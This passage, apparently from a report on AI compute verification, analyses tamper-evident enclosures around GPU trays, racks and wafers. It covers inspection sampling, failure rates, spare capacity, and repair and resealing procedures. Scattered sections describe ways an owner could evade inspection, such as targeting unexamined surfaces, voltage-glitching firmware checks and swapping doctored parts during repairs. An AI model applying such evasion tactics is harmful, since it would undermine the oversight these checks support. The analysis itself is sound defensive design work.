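k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d.

Here *N* is the number of places to look, *S* is the number that contain a violation, and *g* is the desired chance of finding at least one. The table applies the formula to the 1,440 GPUs, with *g* at 95%.

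| Chance that an inspection recognizes an opened enclosure | Chance that 100 inspections find one | Racks to inspect for 95% | Single-GPU enclosures to inspect for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 194 | 208 |
| 75% | 66% | 258 | 278 |
| 50% | 51% | 387 | 416 |
| 25% | 30% | 773 | 832 |

The two sizes probably don't belong in the same row. An inspector can't see about 65% of a rack's wall without pulling the machine out. If the damage were equally likely to be anywhere and the inspector examined only the visible part, *d* would be 35% and the chance of detection with 100 inspections would fall to 40%. An owner who knew which surfaces the inspectors skipped could bring that chance close to zero by damaging only those. Inspectors therefore have to examine the whole wall by eye, at least on some randomly chosen visits, or use electronic sensors for the hidden parts.

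Small enclosures also make better use of the inspectors' time. Fully examining 100 racks means checking 950 square metres of wall. Inspectors could instead examine about 1,200 trays with the same total area, and if they chose trays from across the data centre, they would almost certainly find at least one of 360 opened trays. The advantage is smaller if most of the effort goes into travelling to the site and getting access.

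Inspectors could even have owners mail them small enclosures, such as a GPU or perhaps a tray, but not a rack. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship randomly chosen chips to an inspection site. The proposal is meant to catch smuggling, but the same request would let a laboratory examine a seal much more thoroughly than an inspector in a data hall could.

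Avellar and Grunewald also describe how an ordinary visit can go wrong. In a 2026 case, US prosecutors allege that defendants affiliated with the server maker Super Micro put relabelled, non-working replicas in place of servers that had gone to China. They advise inspectors to check that equipment works, and suggest using cryptographic attestation to confirm a chip's identity. Attestation should distinguish a sealed unit with a guarantee processor from a replica that lacks the key.

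Misses matter because they change the owner's incentives. In the simple model Parshall uses, a rational owner cheats only if the chance of being caught is below

gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

Cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than about 3.3 times the penalty when the chance of detection is 77%, or 1.1 times when it is 51%. The model also depends on misses being independent, which Parshall doubts for repeated visits to the same place. If a state has found a way to open enclosures without leaving a visible mark, *d* is zero for all of them, and extra inspections achieve nothing at any system size.

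### The risk in each break-in

Random inspection treats 20 opened racks and 1,440 opened GPU enclosures alike, but the owner still has to carry out the break-ins. Each one could set off a sensor, interrupt an "all OK" signal or bring in another employee who might talk. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices also keep a log of when they were off, so that the owner has to explain the gaps. (A repair would be a convenient explanation.)

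Suppose each break-in has a 1% chance of exposing the owner. An owner who breaks into 20 racks has an 18% chance of being exposed. The chance rises to 97% for 360 trays, and with 1,440 single-GPU enclosures the owner would almost certainly be caught. For covert misuse, this is the strongest objection to large enclosures. A rack enclosure would have to expose about 17% of break-ins to deter the owner as much as trays that expose 1%, and 52% to match single-GPU enclosures.

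A rack enclosure can have better sensors because 18 trays share the cost, but those sensors must cover more wall. The benefit of small enclosures would shrink if the risks of being caught at each breach were not independent. For example, an owner with a reliable technique and a loyal team might breach the 360th tray as safely as the first.

### Breaking an agreement openly

A state that openly breaks its commitments wants to free its whole fleet before other countries can respond, so the time needed to open all the enclosures matters. If 50 teams each open one enclosure a day, 1,389 rack enclosures take 28 days, 25,000 tray enclosures 500 days, and 100,000 single-GPU enclosures five and a half years.

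The real differences would be smaller if opening a rack took longer than opening a tray, or if the state had to modify every GPU separately once the rack was open. Petrie and Aarne say the feasibility of such a campaign depends on how often the modifications succeed, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each takes. They also point out that a flaw in the guarantee logic could give the state a method that works across its entire fleet. The number of enclosures would then hardly matter.

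Large enclosures have one advantage if they destroy their contents when they detect an intrusion. A state would probably need practice, and 50 failed attempts would destroy 3,600 of its GPUs with rack enclosures but only 200 with tray enclosures. A determined state might well accept losing 3,600 GPUs, which is 3.6% of the fleet. The advantage also seems too small to justify the risk of losing 72 GPUs to every false alarm.

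### A chip enclosure inside a rack enclosure

The usual reply to the objection is to nest the boundaries, with a chip-level enclosure around each GPU inside the rack-level one. An attacker who opened a rack would find its 72 GPUs still sealed. Misusing 1,440 GPUs would take 20 outer breaches and 1,440 inner ones, and freeing the whole fleet would again require breaching 100,000 inner enclosures.

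Inspection could work in layers too. Geist describes how nuclear inspectors combine many crude measurements with a few precise ones. For one group of 200 similar items, the agency's software recommends six quick checks for missing material, three measurements of how much is present, and one laboratory analysis. For sealed racks, inspectors could examine the outer shells of 100 and open only a few to examine the chip enclosures, though they would have to reseal the ones they opened. The inner enclosures could also report their condition electronically.

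Two layers are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If one company designs both, the same mistake or leaked design could defeat both. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs of countries each design and build one of the nested enclosures, so that each country has to trust only its own bloc's enclosure. They think that raising the cost of security from, say, 5% to 10% of the hardware's price would not make the scheme unworkable. But they also guess that developers would accept about 5% to satisfy regulation, so 10% would need stronger political support. A cheaper alternative is for each bloc to build the enclosures for the other's chips, since neither wants its rival to be able to bypass them.

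The inner layer will also take longer to arrive because it needs the chip maker's help. Thiergart and colleagues say that buyers have to negotiate such features before the chip design is final. Existing GPUs could instead have tray enclosures inside the rack enclosure. For one GB300 rack, the 18 tray enclosures and the rack enclosure would have 23.8 square metres of wall in total, 2.5 times as much as the rack enclosure alone. Any part of that wall could have flaws or cause false alarms.

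Someone would also have to decide what a breach of only one layer means. If the outer shell is damaged but every inner enclosure is intact, the records of past work may still be reliable, provided the inner enclosures protect the counters and signing keys. False alarms in the outer shell would then be less serious. On a GB300, intact inner enclosures would not protect the model, because anyone inside the outer shell could probably read the traffic on the links between trays. On a Vera Rubin rack with NVLink encryption switched on, they could protect both the records and the model.

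## How often a sealed machine would fail

Sealed hardware also fails without anyone attacking it. If a technician has to open an enclosure to reach a dead part, the verifier loses some assurance about everything else inside, so it matters how often that would happen.

Suppose a sealed unit contains *n* parts that fail independently, each at a constant rate of *r* per year. The chance that one part survives for *t* years is e^(−rt), so the chance that all of them survive is

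(e^(−rt))ⁿ = e^(−nrt).

This is the survival formula for a single part with a failure rate of *nr*, so the unit runs for 1/(*nr*) years on average before its first failure. If each GPU failed once every ten years, a tray of four would run for 2.5 years on average before a failure, and a rack of 72 for about seven weeks.

Larger enclosures don't make a data centre's GPUs fail more often in total. But opening a sealed tray to reach one dead GPU breaks the seal around three others, and opening a sealed rack breaks it around 71 others.

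### Measured rates

The best-known figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 405B model in 2024. According to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on running a different cluster, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. Meta attributed about 78% of them to hardware, which is about 327. The run used about 2,424 GPU-years, so the rate was

327 ÷ 2,424 = 0.135 hardware interruptions per GPU-year,

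or one every 38 days for 72 GPUs.

Those H100s were in servers of eight, and results from newer clusters vary widely. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, again with 78% due to hardware. In Lablup's own data, 504 B200s, also in servers of eight, had 17 failures in 55 days. For NVL72 racks, the most useful source is Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection AI trained its Beam language model on 6,144 GB300s, and the job recovered from interruptions 103 times in 20.2 days.

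The table converts these figures to a common scale, counting interruptions from all causes. For Meta's later job, it assumes eight GPUs per server.

| Cluster | Interruptions per GPU-year | Average interval for 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 16,384 H100s | 0.17 | 29 days |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 0.10 | 48 days |
| Lablup, 504 B200s | 0.22 | 23 days |
| Reflection AI, 6,144 GB300s | 0.30 | 17 days |

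The GB300 racks have the highest rate, but hardware doesn't account for all of it, because Reflection AI's count includes software faults, storage problems and power failures. If 78% of its interruptions were due to hardware, as at Meta, the interval between hardware interruptions would be 21 days. Reflection AI also found that the frequency of interruptions depended more on the cluster than on its training software. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for Vera Rubin racks, which began shipping only recently.

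Failure rates can vary a great deal even within one company. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, whereas scaling up the failure rate of their 32,000-GPU job proportionally would give one every 50 minutes.

The assumption of independent failures is also too simple. Several power failures disabled Reflection AI's entire fleet, and another fault took down several NVL72 racks at once. A few bad machines can also cause a large share of the problems. At Lablup, three of 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. At Meta, investigators traced 37 interruptions involving corrupted calculations to seven servers. An owner could therefore avoid many failures by running a rack hard for some weeks and replacing any faulty trays before sealing it.

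### Interruptions and replacements

Most large training jobs stop whenever a single GPU does, so these counts include many faults that nobody had to repair by hand. Ten of Lablup's 17 failures produced one of the error codes that Nvidia's driver assigns to GPU faults. Nvidia prescribes resetting the GPU for six of those ten, rebooting the server for two and restarting the program for two. Operators can do all of this remotely, so a sealed rack could stay closed as long as its guarantee processor let the commands through.

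*SAKURAONE* (2026), a paper about an AI cluster of that name, gives a rare count of hardware replacements. The cluster's operators recorded 21 faults in three months and resolved most of them within minutes by restarting a server. Three faults required the vendor to replace hardware: a GPU tray, an NVLink module and a network transceiver.

If one interruption in seven requires a new part, a rack would need about three replacements a year at Reflection AI's interruption rate and about one at the lower of Meta's two rates. The annual replacement rate per GPU would be between 1.5% and 4.3%. These estimates are very rough because the one-in-seven ratio is based on only three replacements in a different kind of cluster.

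These figures may also be too low. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many cases needing vendor repair. If those rates applied to each compute tray in an NVL72 rack, the rack would have about four to 11 hardware failures a year. A sealed rack with no spare capacity would probably need opening at least once a year, and perhaps every month or two.

### Spares inside the seal

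The owner could instead install more accelerators than the work requires and leave the ones that fail in place. Petrie and Aarne compare this with solid-state drives, which keep reserve memory to replace regions that wear out.

Reflection AI already runs its racks in a similar way, though not for security. Its main job uses 16 of the 18 compute trays in each rack, or 64 of the 72 GPUs. The other two trays run less urgent work and can take over when a tray fails. This 11% reserve is consistent with *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025), which calculated from two and a half years of errors on the Delta supercomputer that larger systems would need 5% to 20% more hardware than the work itself required.

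To see how long such a reserve would last in a sealed rack, suppose that each GPU has a 5% chance of failing permanently each year, slightly above the higher estimate of 4.3%. The rack still has 64 working GPUs if no more than eight have failed. If *p* is the chance that a given GPU has failed by now, the probability of this is

Σ C(72, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁷²⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 8.

After one year *p* is 5%, and the rack has a 99% chance of still having its 64 GPUs. After two years *p* is 9.75%, and the chance falls to 73%.

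This assumes that the rack can retire GPUs one at a time. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) notes that in the similar GB200 racks it is often simpler to drop a whole tray when one of its GPUs fails. The chance that a tray loses at least one of its four GPUs in a year is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. The rack can spare only two trays, so its chance of still having 64 GPUs after a year is then 32%. The table extends the calculation to three years and adds a lower loss rate.

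| Time sealed | 5% yearly loss, GPUs retired singly | 5% yearly loss, whole trays retired | 1% yearly loss, whole trays retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 99% | 32% | 97% |
| Two years | 73% | 3% | 84% |
| Three years | 28% | 0.2% | 66% |

If the loss rate were 5% and each failure retired a whole tray, an owner who wanted to be 99% sure of the rack's capacity after a year could count on only 11 trays, or 44 GPUs. Software that kept a damaged tray's three healthy GPUs working would therefore be very valuable. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* proposes training software that keeps a partly failed rack running, if necessary with extra power to the remaining GPUs so that they don't slow down the other racks.

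Spare GPUs are expensive. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the price of a GB200 rack at $3.1 million for a typical large cloud company, so eight idle GPUs would account for about $340,000, or 11%. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept 5% to satisfy regulation. Owners who already keep two trays in reserve would pay little extra at first. But they normally restore that reserve by repairing failed trays, and in a sealed rack it would only shrink.

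Dead GPUs also complicate verification, because an owner who has to account for a rack's whole capacity could declare a working GPU dead and use it for hidden work. The guarantee processor would have to cut off every retired GPU's data or power and get receipts for whatever the spares were doing.

### Switches, cables and coolant

Spare GPUs don't help when the failed part serves the whole rack. NVLink errors were Lablup's most common type of failure, with five of 17 cases. Lablup contrasts this with data from the Chinese company ByteDance, where NVLink accounted for only 1.7% of faults. The comparison is loose, because the two companies detected faults differently and five cases is a small sample. But Lablup's servers connect only eight GPUs over NVLink, and an NVL72 rack has much more NVLink hardware that could fail. Reflection AI reports that faulty switches caused most of the NVLink faults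 in its racks.

A GB300 GPU spreads its NVLink connections over 18 switch chips, so it would lose about 6% of its NVLink bandwidth if one chip failed, and 11% if a switch tray, which holds two chips, failed. If Nvidia's software can keep the rack running on the remaining connections, the owner might accept the loss and leave the seal intact. Otherwise, somebody would have to open the rack after a single switch failure.

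The copper backplane has no obvious substitute. Patel and Nishball wrote in August 2025 that the backplane in GB200 racks was still not very reliable, even after extensive testing before use, and that operators lacked good tools for finding its faults. They also said nobody had yet completed a large training run on these racks. Reflection AI has since trained Beam on the GB300 version, so the technology has evidently matured, but the company's report gives no failure rate for the backplane.

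External network links seem less troublesome. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites data from Alibaba in which 0.057% of the links between network adapters and switches failed each month. At that rate, the 72 links that connect a rack's GPUs to other racks would have one failure every two years, and some of those failures would be in cables or switches outside the enclosure.

Coolant leaks are a more serious concern. Tom's Hardware's *Large scale shipments of Nvidia GB300 servers tipped to start in September*, citing the trade publication DigiTimes, reports that quick-connect fittings in GB200 racks tended to leak despite passing factory stress tests. Data centres responded with localized shutdowns and more leak testing. A technician would have to open a sealed rack to fix a leak. If the rack has enough spare GPUs, leaks and faults in shared parts may well determine how long it can stay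 closed.

### Spares in a TPU grid

Petrie and Aarne argue that spares suit a machine like the NVL72 better than a grid like Google's TPU rack. Every GPU in an NVL72 rack connects to central switches, so any working GPU can replace any other. In a TPU rack, each chip has a fixed position in the 64-chip cube and passes data along for its neighbours, so one failed chip disrupts the routing of data. A spare chip elsewhere in the rack would have the wrong connections to replace it.

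Google deals with this by replacing the whole cube. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in TPU v4 pods, which have 64 cubes. When monitoring software finds a serious fault, the scheduler stops the affected job and chooses a set of healthy cubes. The optical switches connect these cubes into the required shape, and the job resumes from its last saved state.

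This makes large jobs much easier to place. *TPU v4* (2023) puts CPU host availability at 99.0% to 99.9%. At 99%, the chance that all 1,024 hosts in a pod are working at once is about 0.003%. But the chance that all 16 hosts in one cube are working is 85%, so about 54 of the 64 cubes should be usable at any time. That is enough for a 3,072-chip job, which needs 48 cubes, but not for one that needs the entire pod.

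The optical switches can fail too, but the pod tolerates this well. Losing one switch breaks a regular pattern of links, and the TPUs route data around the gaps. Zu and colleagues measured an 8% loss of throughput in the worst of three cases and almost none in the other two. They report overall availability of 99.98% with this rerouting. The switches are in separate racks, so technicians could repair them without opening a sealed TPU rack.

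*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes another refinement for jobs spread over several pods. When hardware fails, the job drops the affected slice, loses tens of seconds, and continues at about 97% of normal speed while the slice recovers. Google evidently gets good results from a grid even with several hardware interruptions an hour, as the Gemini run had.

But all of this works only because Google sends faulty hardware for repair, tests it and returns it to the pool. If nobody could open the racks, the pool would shrink very quickly. Suppose again that 5% of chips fail permanently each year. An Ironwood pod can keep 16 of its 144 cubes in reserve, which is 11%, the same proportion as eight GPUs out of 72. The comparison below shows the average time before each machine has too few working units left.

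| Machine | Reserve | What one dead chip removes | Average time until the reserve is insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 rack | 8 of 72 GPUs | One GPU | 2.6 years |
| NVL72 rack | 2 of 18 trays | A tray of four GPUs | 10 months |
| Ironwood pod with sealed racks | 16 of 144 cubes | A cube of 64 TPUs | 14 days |

With a loss rate of 1%, the Ironwood pod would last about ten weeks. Large jobs need complete cubes, but the damaged cubes would still have some use because Google also runs jobs smaller than a cube. A cube that loses one four-chip tray still has an intact block of 32 chips, half its total.

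A simulation in *InfinitePOD* (Shou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) at first seems to contradict this comparison. It used a 160-day record of faults from a cluster of about 3,000 GPUs to calculate the share of GPUs each design would waste when jobs run in groups of 32. The results were nearly the same, at 9.67% for the NVL72 and 10.30% for the TPU v4 design.

The causes of the waste are different, though. Two groups of 32 fit into a rack of 72 with eight GPUs left over, so the NVL72 wastes 11% even when nothing is broken. Those eight GPUs can serve as spares, and the waste actually falls as some of them fail. A TPU cube divides evenly into two groups of 32, so its waste must come mainly from faults. Shou and colleagues themselves describe a fault as affecting one server in the NVL72 but a whole cube in TPU v4. (They were also promoting a rival design, which wasted only 0.44%.)

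Petrie and Aarne's claim therefore holds for a sealed rack. Google's optical switches make a grid resilient by substituting a whole spare rack for one with a fault. This works well if technicians can repair racks quickly, or if the enclosures are small enough that they can swap a sealed tray, but it works badly if the racks have to stay shut.

Different wiring could make failures less disruptive. *LUMION* (2025) proposes adding spare TPUs to a rack and using programmable optical connections to swap one in for a failed chip. *Morphlux* (2025) argues for reducing the damage from single failures because there may not be enough unused servers to move every job that a failed chip interrupts. Google's TPU 8i may already be easier to seal than Ironwood, because a dead tray in one of its fully connected 32-chip groups should not block traffic between the other trays.

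### Wafers

Cerebras builds spare cores into each processor and routes data around bad ones, because a wafer is so large that some of its cores will almost certainly have manufacturing defects. Xie and colleagues report that the company is still improving this technique, which also covers the channels between cores, and its methods of recovering from errors.

When a WSE-3 core fails, the machine loses only about 49 kilobytes of memory, because the wafer's 44 gigabytes are spread over 900,000 cores. A failed GPU in a GB300 rack takes 288 gigabytes with it. If Cerebras can also bypass cores that fail in service, most failures on the wafer would never require anyone to open the enclosure. It is unclear how many spare cores a new wafer has left for this.

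Spare cores cannot compensate for failures in the equipment around the wafer, and whether that equipment can be serviced depends heavily on where the boundary is. Sealing a CS-3 chassis would make its replaceable pumps and power supplies inaccessible. In the CS-4, Cerebras moved the pumps and heat exchangers out of the rack, and the main power supplies are outside the backpacks, so a seal around a backpack would leave all of these accessible.

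The backpack would still contain the last stage of power conversion, the control electronics, the cooling connections and the input-output modules. A failed input-output module could cut off some or all of the wafer's communication, even if its cores still worked. Cerebras doesn't appear to have published failure rates for any of these parts. Failure records from the CS-3 might not be a good guide, because a CS-4 backpack draws over 40 kilowatts, far more than the CS-3, and more heat and higher currents tend to wear out electronics faster.

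A spare for any of these parts would have to be another complete backpack. Suppose, for illustration, that a model needs 20 wafers and each backpack has a 10% chance of failing in a year. With exactly 20 backpacks, there is a 12% chance that all of them survive the year. Eight CS-4 racks hold 24 backpacks, and with four in reserve, the chance that at least 20 survive rises to 91%. The reserve requires 20% more hardware, but operators can replace a failed backpack without breaking the seal on any other.

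## Repairing and resealing a sealed machine

If a sealed rack has no spare capacity, technicians will probably have to open it at least once a year. They can replace some failed parts while the rack is running, but to reach others they have to take almost everything out.

### What technicians replace today

In its service manual for the GB200 NVL72 rack, Nvidia (2025) lists only three parts that customers can replace: the power supplies, the module that manages each power shelf, and the cache drives in the compute trays. Lenovo sells GB300 racks, and its *Hardware replacement procedures* let customers replace the same three parts and a few mechanical pieces, but reserve the rest for trained technicians.

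Lenovo's *NVLink switch tray replacement (trained technician only)* requires these technicians to have certification from Lenovo. However, Lenovo also assigns tools and tasks to a "self-maintainer", apparently a customer with its own qualified staff, so the owner of a large data centre might do every repair itself.

To replace a compute tray, a technician switches off only that tray and slides it out onto a lift. Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* then has the technician blow out the coolant with compressed air, fill the pipes with nitrogen, and send the tray back to Lenovo without its drives, in a plastic bag with a tamper label. Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray* calls for mostly the same tools and also has the technician switch off only the tray being removed.

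The parts behind the trays take much more work. Before replacing a block of NVLink cables, technicians have to disconnect the rack's power, pull out every compute and switch tray, and loosen 54 screws, according to Lenovo's *Remove a cable cartridge from the rack*. For the busbar, Lenovo's *Remove the busbar* requires taking out the power shelves and management switches as well as the trays. For a coolant manifold, Lenovo's *Remove a manifold from the rack* adds the cable cartridges, which leaves little in the rack except pipes and metal.

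Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described even tray repairs as more disruptive than Lenovo's instructions suggest. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that to replace something today, "we literally take the entire rack down", whether the fault is in NVLink or in one of the nodes. Both accounts could be right if Lenovo is describing what a technician can safely unplug and Huang is describing what happens to a job that spans the rack. Huang was also promoting Vera Rubin, in which he said operators can pull out an NVLink switch tray and keep going. According to Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack-Scale AI Architecture*, Nvidia says Rubin racks can be assembled and serviced up to 18 times faster than Blackwell racks, partly because their trays have no internal cables.

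Cerebras has gone furthest in making the whole processor a replaceable part, the CS-4 backpack. If sensors detect a leak or condensation, the backpack enters a safe state and cuts its own power. Xie and colleagues report that swapping wafers in the field has been difficult and that Cerebras is still working on it.

Google doesn't appear to have published a repair manual for its TPU racks, but its engineers have outlined the process. Zu and colleagues write that software diagnoses a faulty machine, with a technician's help if necessary, and that the machine must pass automated tests before it takes new jobs. Software can also steer jobs away from a single bad link while somebody repairs it. On Ironwood, each chip repeats a random sample of its own calculations to catch errors. Jouppi and colleagues report that when this exposes a defective unit, operators immediately use the optical switches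 to take it out of service, then repair it later.

Google can delay repairs because it plans for some racks to be faulty at any time. In *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, Vasudev and Pichika (2026) expect at least 130 of an Ironwood pod's 144 cubes to be fully healthy for 95% of the month.

### What could stay outside the boundary

An enclosure that contains fewer parts has to be opened less often. The table sorts the parts of a GB300 rack. The last column is inferred from what each part does.

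| Part | Who replaces it | What has to stop | Could it stay outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply or its controller | Customer | Nothing | Yes |
| Power shelf | Certified technician | The shelf, and perhaps more | Yes |
| Cache drive | Customer | Nothing, or its tray | Yes, if hardware inside encrypts the data |
| Compute tray | Certified technician | The tray | No |
| NVLink switch tray | Certified technician | The tray | Only with NVLink encryption on and SHARP off |
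| NVLink cable cartridge | Certified technician | The rack | Only with NVLink encryption on |
| Busbar or coolant manifold | Certified technician | The rack | Yes with tray enclosures, no with a rack enclosure |

Power supplies are the easiest parts to leave outside the seal. Technicians can swap one in a GB200 rack while the rack runs, as long as at least four power shelves are healthy. But an owner who controls the power supply could use it for attacks like those Petrie and Aarne describe, in which a brief voltage change while a chip checks its firmware's signature makes the chip accept a forgery. The guarantee processor would therefore need its own protection against sudden voltage changes.

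It is less clear whether drives can sit outside the boundary. Lenovo calls the GB300's cache drives hot-swappable, whereas Nvidia's GB200 manual requires technicians to switch off the tray first. Either way, a drive outside the boundary is safe only if the guarantee processor holds the encryption key and can detect when somebody has restored an old copy of the data. Nvidia instructs technicians to turn encryption off before rebuilding the set of drives and to turn it on again "if desired", and it asks customers to send back the failed drive. A sealed machine would have to keep encryption on throughout.

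The need to repair the busbar and manifolds is a strong reason to use small enclosures. If each tray has its own seal, technicians can empty the rack to reach a leaking manifold without breaking any seals, whereas with a single seal around the rack they would have to expose every GPU at once.

### Eight hours without a rack

Suppose a repair takes eight hours. If only one compute tray has to stop, the owner loses

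4 GPUs × 8 hours = 32 GPU-hours.

If the whole rack has to stop, the loss is

72 GPUs × 8 hours = 576 GPU-hours.

Stopping the rack loses 18 times as many GPU-hours, but if Huang is right about current racks, owners already lose that many without any seals. The loss is also small, because 576 GPU-hours is less than 0.1% of the 630,720 that a rack provides in a year.

Waiting for permission to open the rack could waste far more GPU-hours. If a leak stops a sealed rack and the inspectors take five days to arrive, the owner loses 72 × (120 + 8) = 9,216 GPU-hours, or 1.5% of the year's capacity. Three such faults a year would raise the loss to 4.4%, close to the 5% that developers might accept under regulation. A failed compute tray is less urgent because the other 17 can keep working until the inspectors come, so the loss is 4 × 120 + 576 = 1,056 GPU-hours.

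### Four ways to repair a sealed rack

An owner could leave the enclosure shut for good, swap the whole sealed unit and have a trusted depot repair it, open it on site under supervision, or put sealed trays inside an outer shell that opens. The table compares these for a data centre with 1,000 racks. It assumes that each rack has three failed compute trays a year, that hands-on work takes eight hours, that inspectors take five days to arrive, and that a unit spends 30 days away for depot repair. With 3,000 repairs a year, the number of units away at any time is then

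3,000 × 30 ÷ 365 = 247.

| Repair method | GPU-hours lost per failed tray | Spare stock | Who has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never open the rack | 35,040 a year | Idle GPUs in every rack | Whoever closed the rack |
| Swap sealed trays | 32 | About 247 trays | The depot |
| Swap sealed racks | At least 576 | About 247 racks | The depot |
| Open the rack on site | 1,056 | Ordinary spare trays | The inspectors |
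| Open an outer shell around sealed trays | 32 to 576 | About 247 trays | The depot, and sometimes inspectors |

The averages understate the stock somewhat, because an owner would want a margin for months with more failures than usual.

### Leaving the enclosure shut

If nobody may ever reopen the enclosure, built-in spares take over from failed parts until the owner retires the whole machine. This arrangement is the easiest to verify because any sign of opening is a breach, and the owner can't pass off a break-in as a repair.

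Leaving a dead tray in place for a year also wastes 4 × 8,760 = 35,040 GPU-hours, as much as 61 eight-hour stoppages of the entire rack. With tray-sized enclosures, the owner could throw away one tray at a time, but at the price Huang gives, about $3 million a rack, discarding three a year would cost up to $500,000, so most owners would want some way to repair them.

### Swapping sealed units

For a depot repair, the guarantee processor signs its last receipts and erases its keys. A technician removes the failed unit unopened and installs a sealed spare that the verifier has already registered. The depot checks the seals on the failed unit before opening it, then repairs it, reseals it and adds it to the stock of spares.

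Lenovo already does much of this for ordinary trays. Technicians attach a tag with their name, the date and the nitrogen pressure in the coolant pipes. The pressure is a crude tamper check because opening the pipes would release the gas, but anybody with a nitrogen cylinder could refill them. Lenovo's rule that the drives come out first would need to change if the drives were sealed inside the enclosure. Erasing their encryption key would then make the data unreadable before the tray left the building.

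A corrupt depot could hide a device in thousands of machines. Under domestic regulation, the manufacturer would be a natural choice to run the depot. Rival states would probably insist on staff from both sides, and on taking apart a random sample of the units it finishes. The depot could also return a randomly chosen unit instead of the one the owner sent in, so an owner who bribed an employee couldn't count on getting a particular doctored unit back.

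Transport gives the owner another chance to cheat. With 247 trays away for repair, the paperwork would list 988 GPUs as outside the data centre and not in use, but the owner might run some of them at a secret site. Their guarantee processors would record the work unless the owner broke in, and the depot would then find the damage. The owner's best plan might be to keep those trays from reaching the depot, so a missing tray should count as a broken seal.

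This method suits small units much better than large ones. The 247 spare trays contain as many GPUs as 14 racks and would cost about $41 million at Huang's price. If the sealed unit is the rack, the same number of repairs keeps 247 racks out of service, at a cost of $740 million, a quarter of the fleet's price.

Depot repair also suits Cerebras backpacks. In the earlier illustration, with 20 wafers in use and a 10% yearly failure rate, four spares had only a 91% chance of lasting a year without repairs. If a depot returns each failed backpack within 30 days, an average of 0.16 backpacks are away at any time, and a single spare is enough about 99% of the time. That spare would cost at least half a million dollars, judging by Xie and colleagues' estimate of over $20 million for a system of 20 to 40 wafers.

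### Opening the rack under supervision

On-site repair avoids the need for most of the spare stock, but inspectors have to be present. They check the seals, wait for the guarantee processor to save its receipts and erase its keys, watch the technician replace the part, and then reseal the rack. In a data centre with 1,000 racks this would happen about eight times a day, so the inspectors would have to work there permanently. The owner could reduce the number of visits by letting failed trays accumulate and replacing several at once.

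Cameras could take over some of the monitoring, and Petrie and Aarne note that data centres typically already have them. A camera can show that a technician opened only the declared rack and removed one tray, but not what is inside the replacement. It would therefore miss the simplest way to hide tampering in a repair, which is to install a doctored part that looks right from outside.

Large repairs would be hard to supervise even with inspectors present. During a manifold replacement, 18 compute trays, nine switch trays and up to eight power shelves are out of the rack, and the owner could quickly swap one tray for a prepared copy. Inspectors could number and seal each tray as it comes out, in effect giving each one its own enclosure for the length of the repair.

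### Opening only the outer shell

Giving each tray its own permanent seal would be simpler. A technician could then open the outer shell, swap a sealed tray for a sealed spare, and close the shell, leaving any work inside the trays to the depot.

NVLink encryption on a Vera Rubin rack defeats taps and foreign accelerators, so a technician might not need an inspector, and the rest of the rack could keep working. The guarantee processors would log when the shell opened and closed, and inspectors could compare the log with the repair records on their next visit. This would take 32 GPU-hours.

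A GB300 rack is less convenient. Its NVLink traffic is probably unencrypted, so the rack would have to stop while the shell was open, losing 576 GPU-hours. Someone trustworthy would also have to check that the technician hadn't left a tap on the cables or connected an extra accelerator. This is still easier than supervising repairs to unsealed trays, because inspectors can check the outside of 18 sealed boxes without knowing what every component inside should look like. The nine switch trays would also need enclosures, or else the same scrutiny as any other unsealed part.

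### Closing it again

Resealing a machine requires a new seal, and the verifier also has to establish again that the contents are genuine and that only this machine holds its keys. Petrie and Aarne don't give a procedure for this, so the steps below are inferred, partly from mechanisms they propose for other purposes.

Inspectors or depot staff need to examine the old seals before anyone opens the enclosure for repair, because opening it destroys evidence. They also need to treat damage as a breach, whatever the owner says about the fault. Otherwise, an owner who had already broken in could report a fault and have the damaged panel replaced during the repair.

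The guarantee processor then signs its final receipts and erases its secrets. It can't do this if it is the part that failed, so it should send receipts outside the enclosure regularly. With hourly receipts, a sudden failure would leave at most four GPU-hours unaccounted for in a tray, or 72 in a rack.

Replacement parts need checking too. Attestation can prove that a new GPU holds a key from the manufacturer, but it doesn't rule out a hidden device soldered beside the GPU. Cables and power converters may have no key. For cheap parts, inspectors could ask the owner for ten, choose one at random to install and take the other nine apart. If the owner had doctored one of the ten, there would be a 90% chance that inspectors would take it apart rather than install it.

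Once the enclosure is closed, inspectors apply new seals and photograph their random patterns. If the wall contains a physically unclonable function (PUF), opening it will probably have changed some of the electrical properties that produced the old key. That key can then no longer be recovered, so the machine has to measure the wall again, derive a new key, and store new error-correction data so that it can recover the new key later. It should take these measurements both cold and under full load, since the wall expands as it warms up. Before the measurements begin, inspectors must be sure that an attacker has left nothing inside the enclosure, because otherwise the machine could pass later checks with the attacker's changes still in place.

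The guarantee processor also needs a new signing key, even if the old one seems safe, because someone might have copied the old key while the enclosure was open and could use it to make an unprotected machine look genuine. The processor generates the new key internally and publishes only the public half. For firmware updates, Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring signatures from a minimum number of designated parties, and the same rule could apply to accepting a new key. For example, two rival states might both have to sign before a repaired tray could rejoin a cluster.

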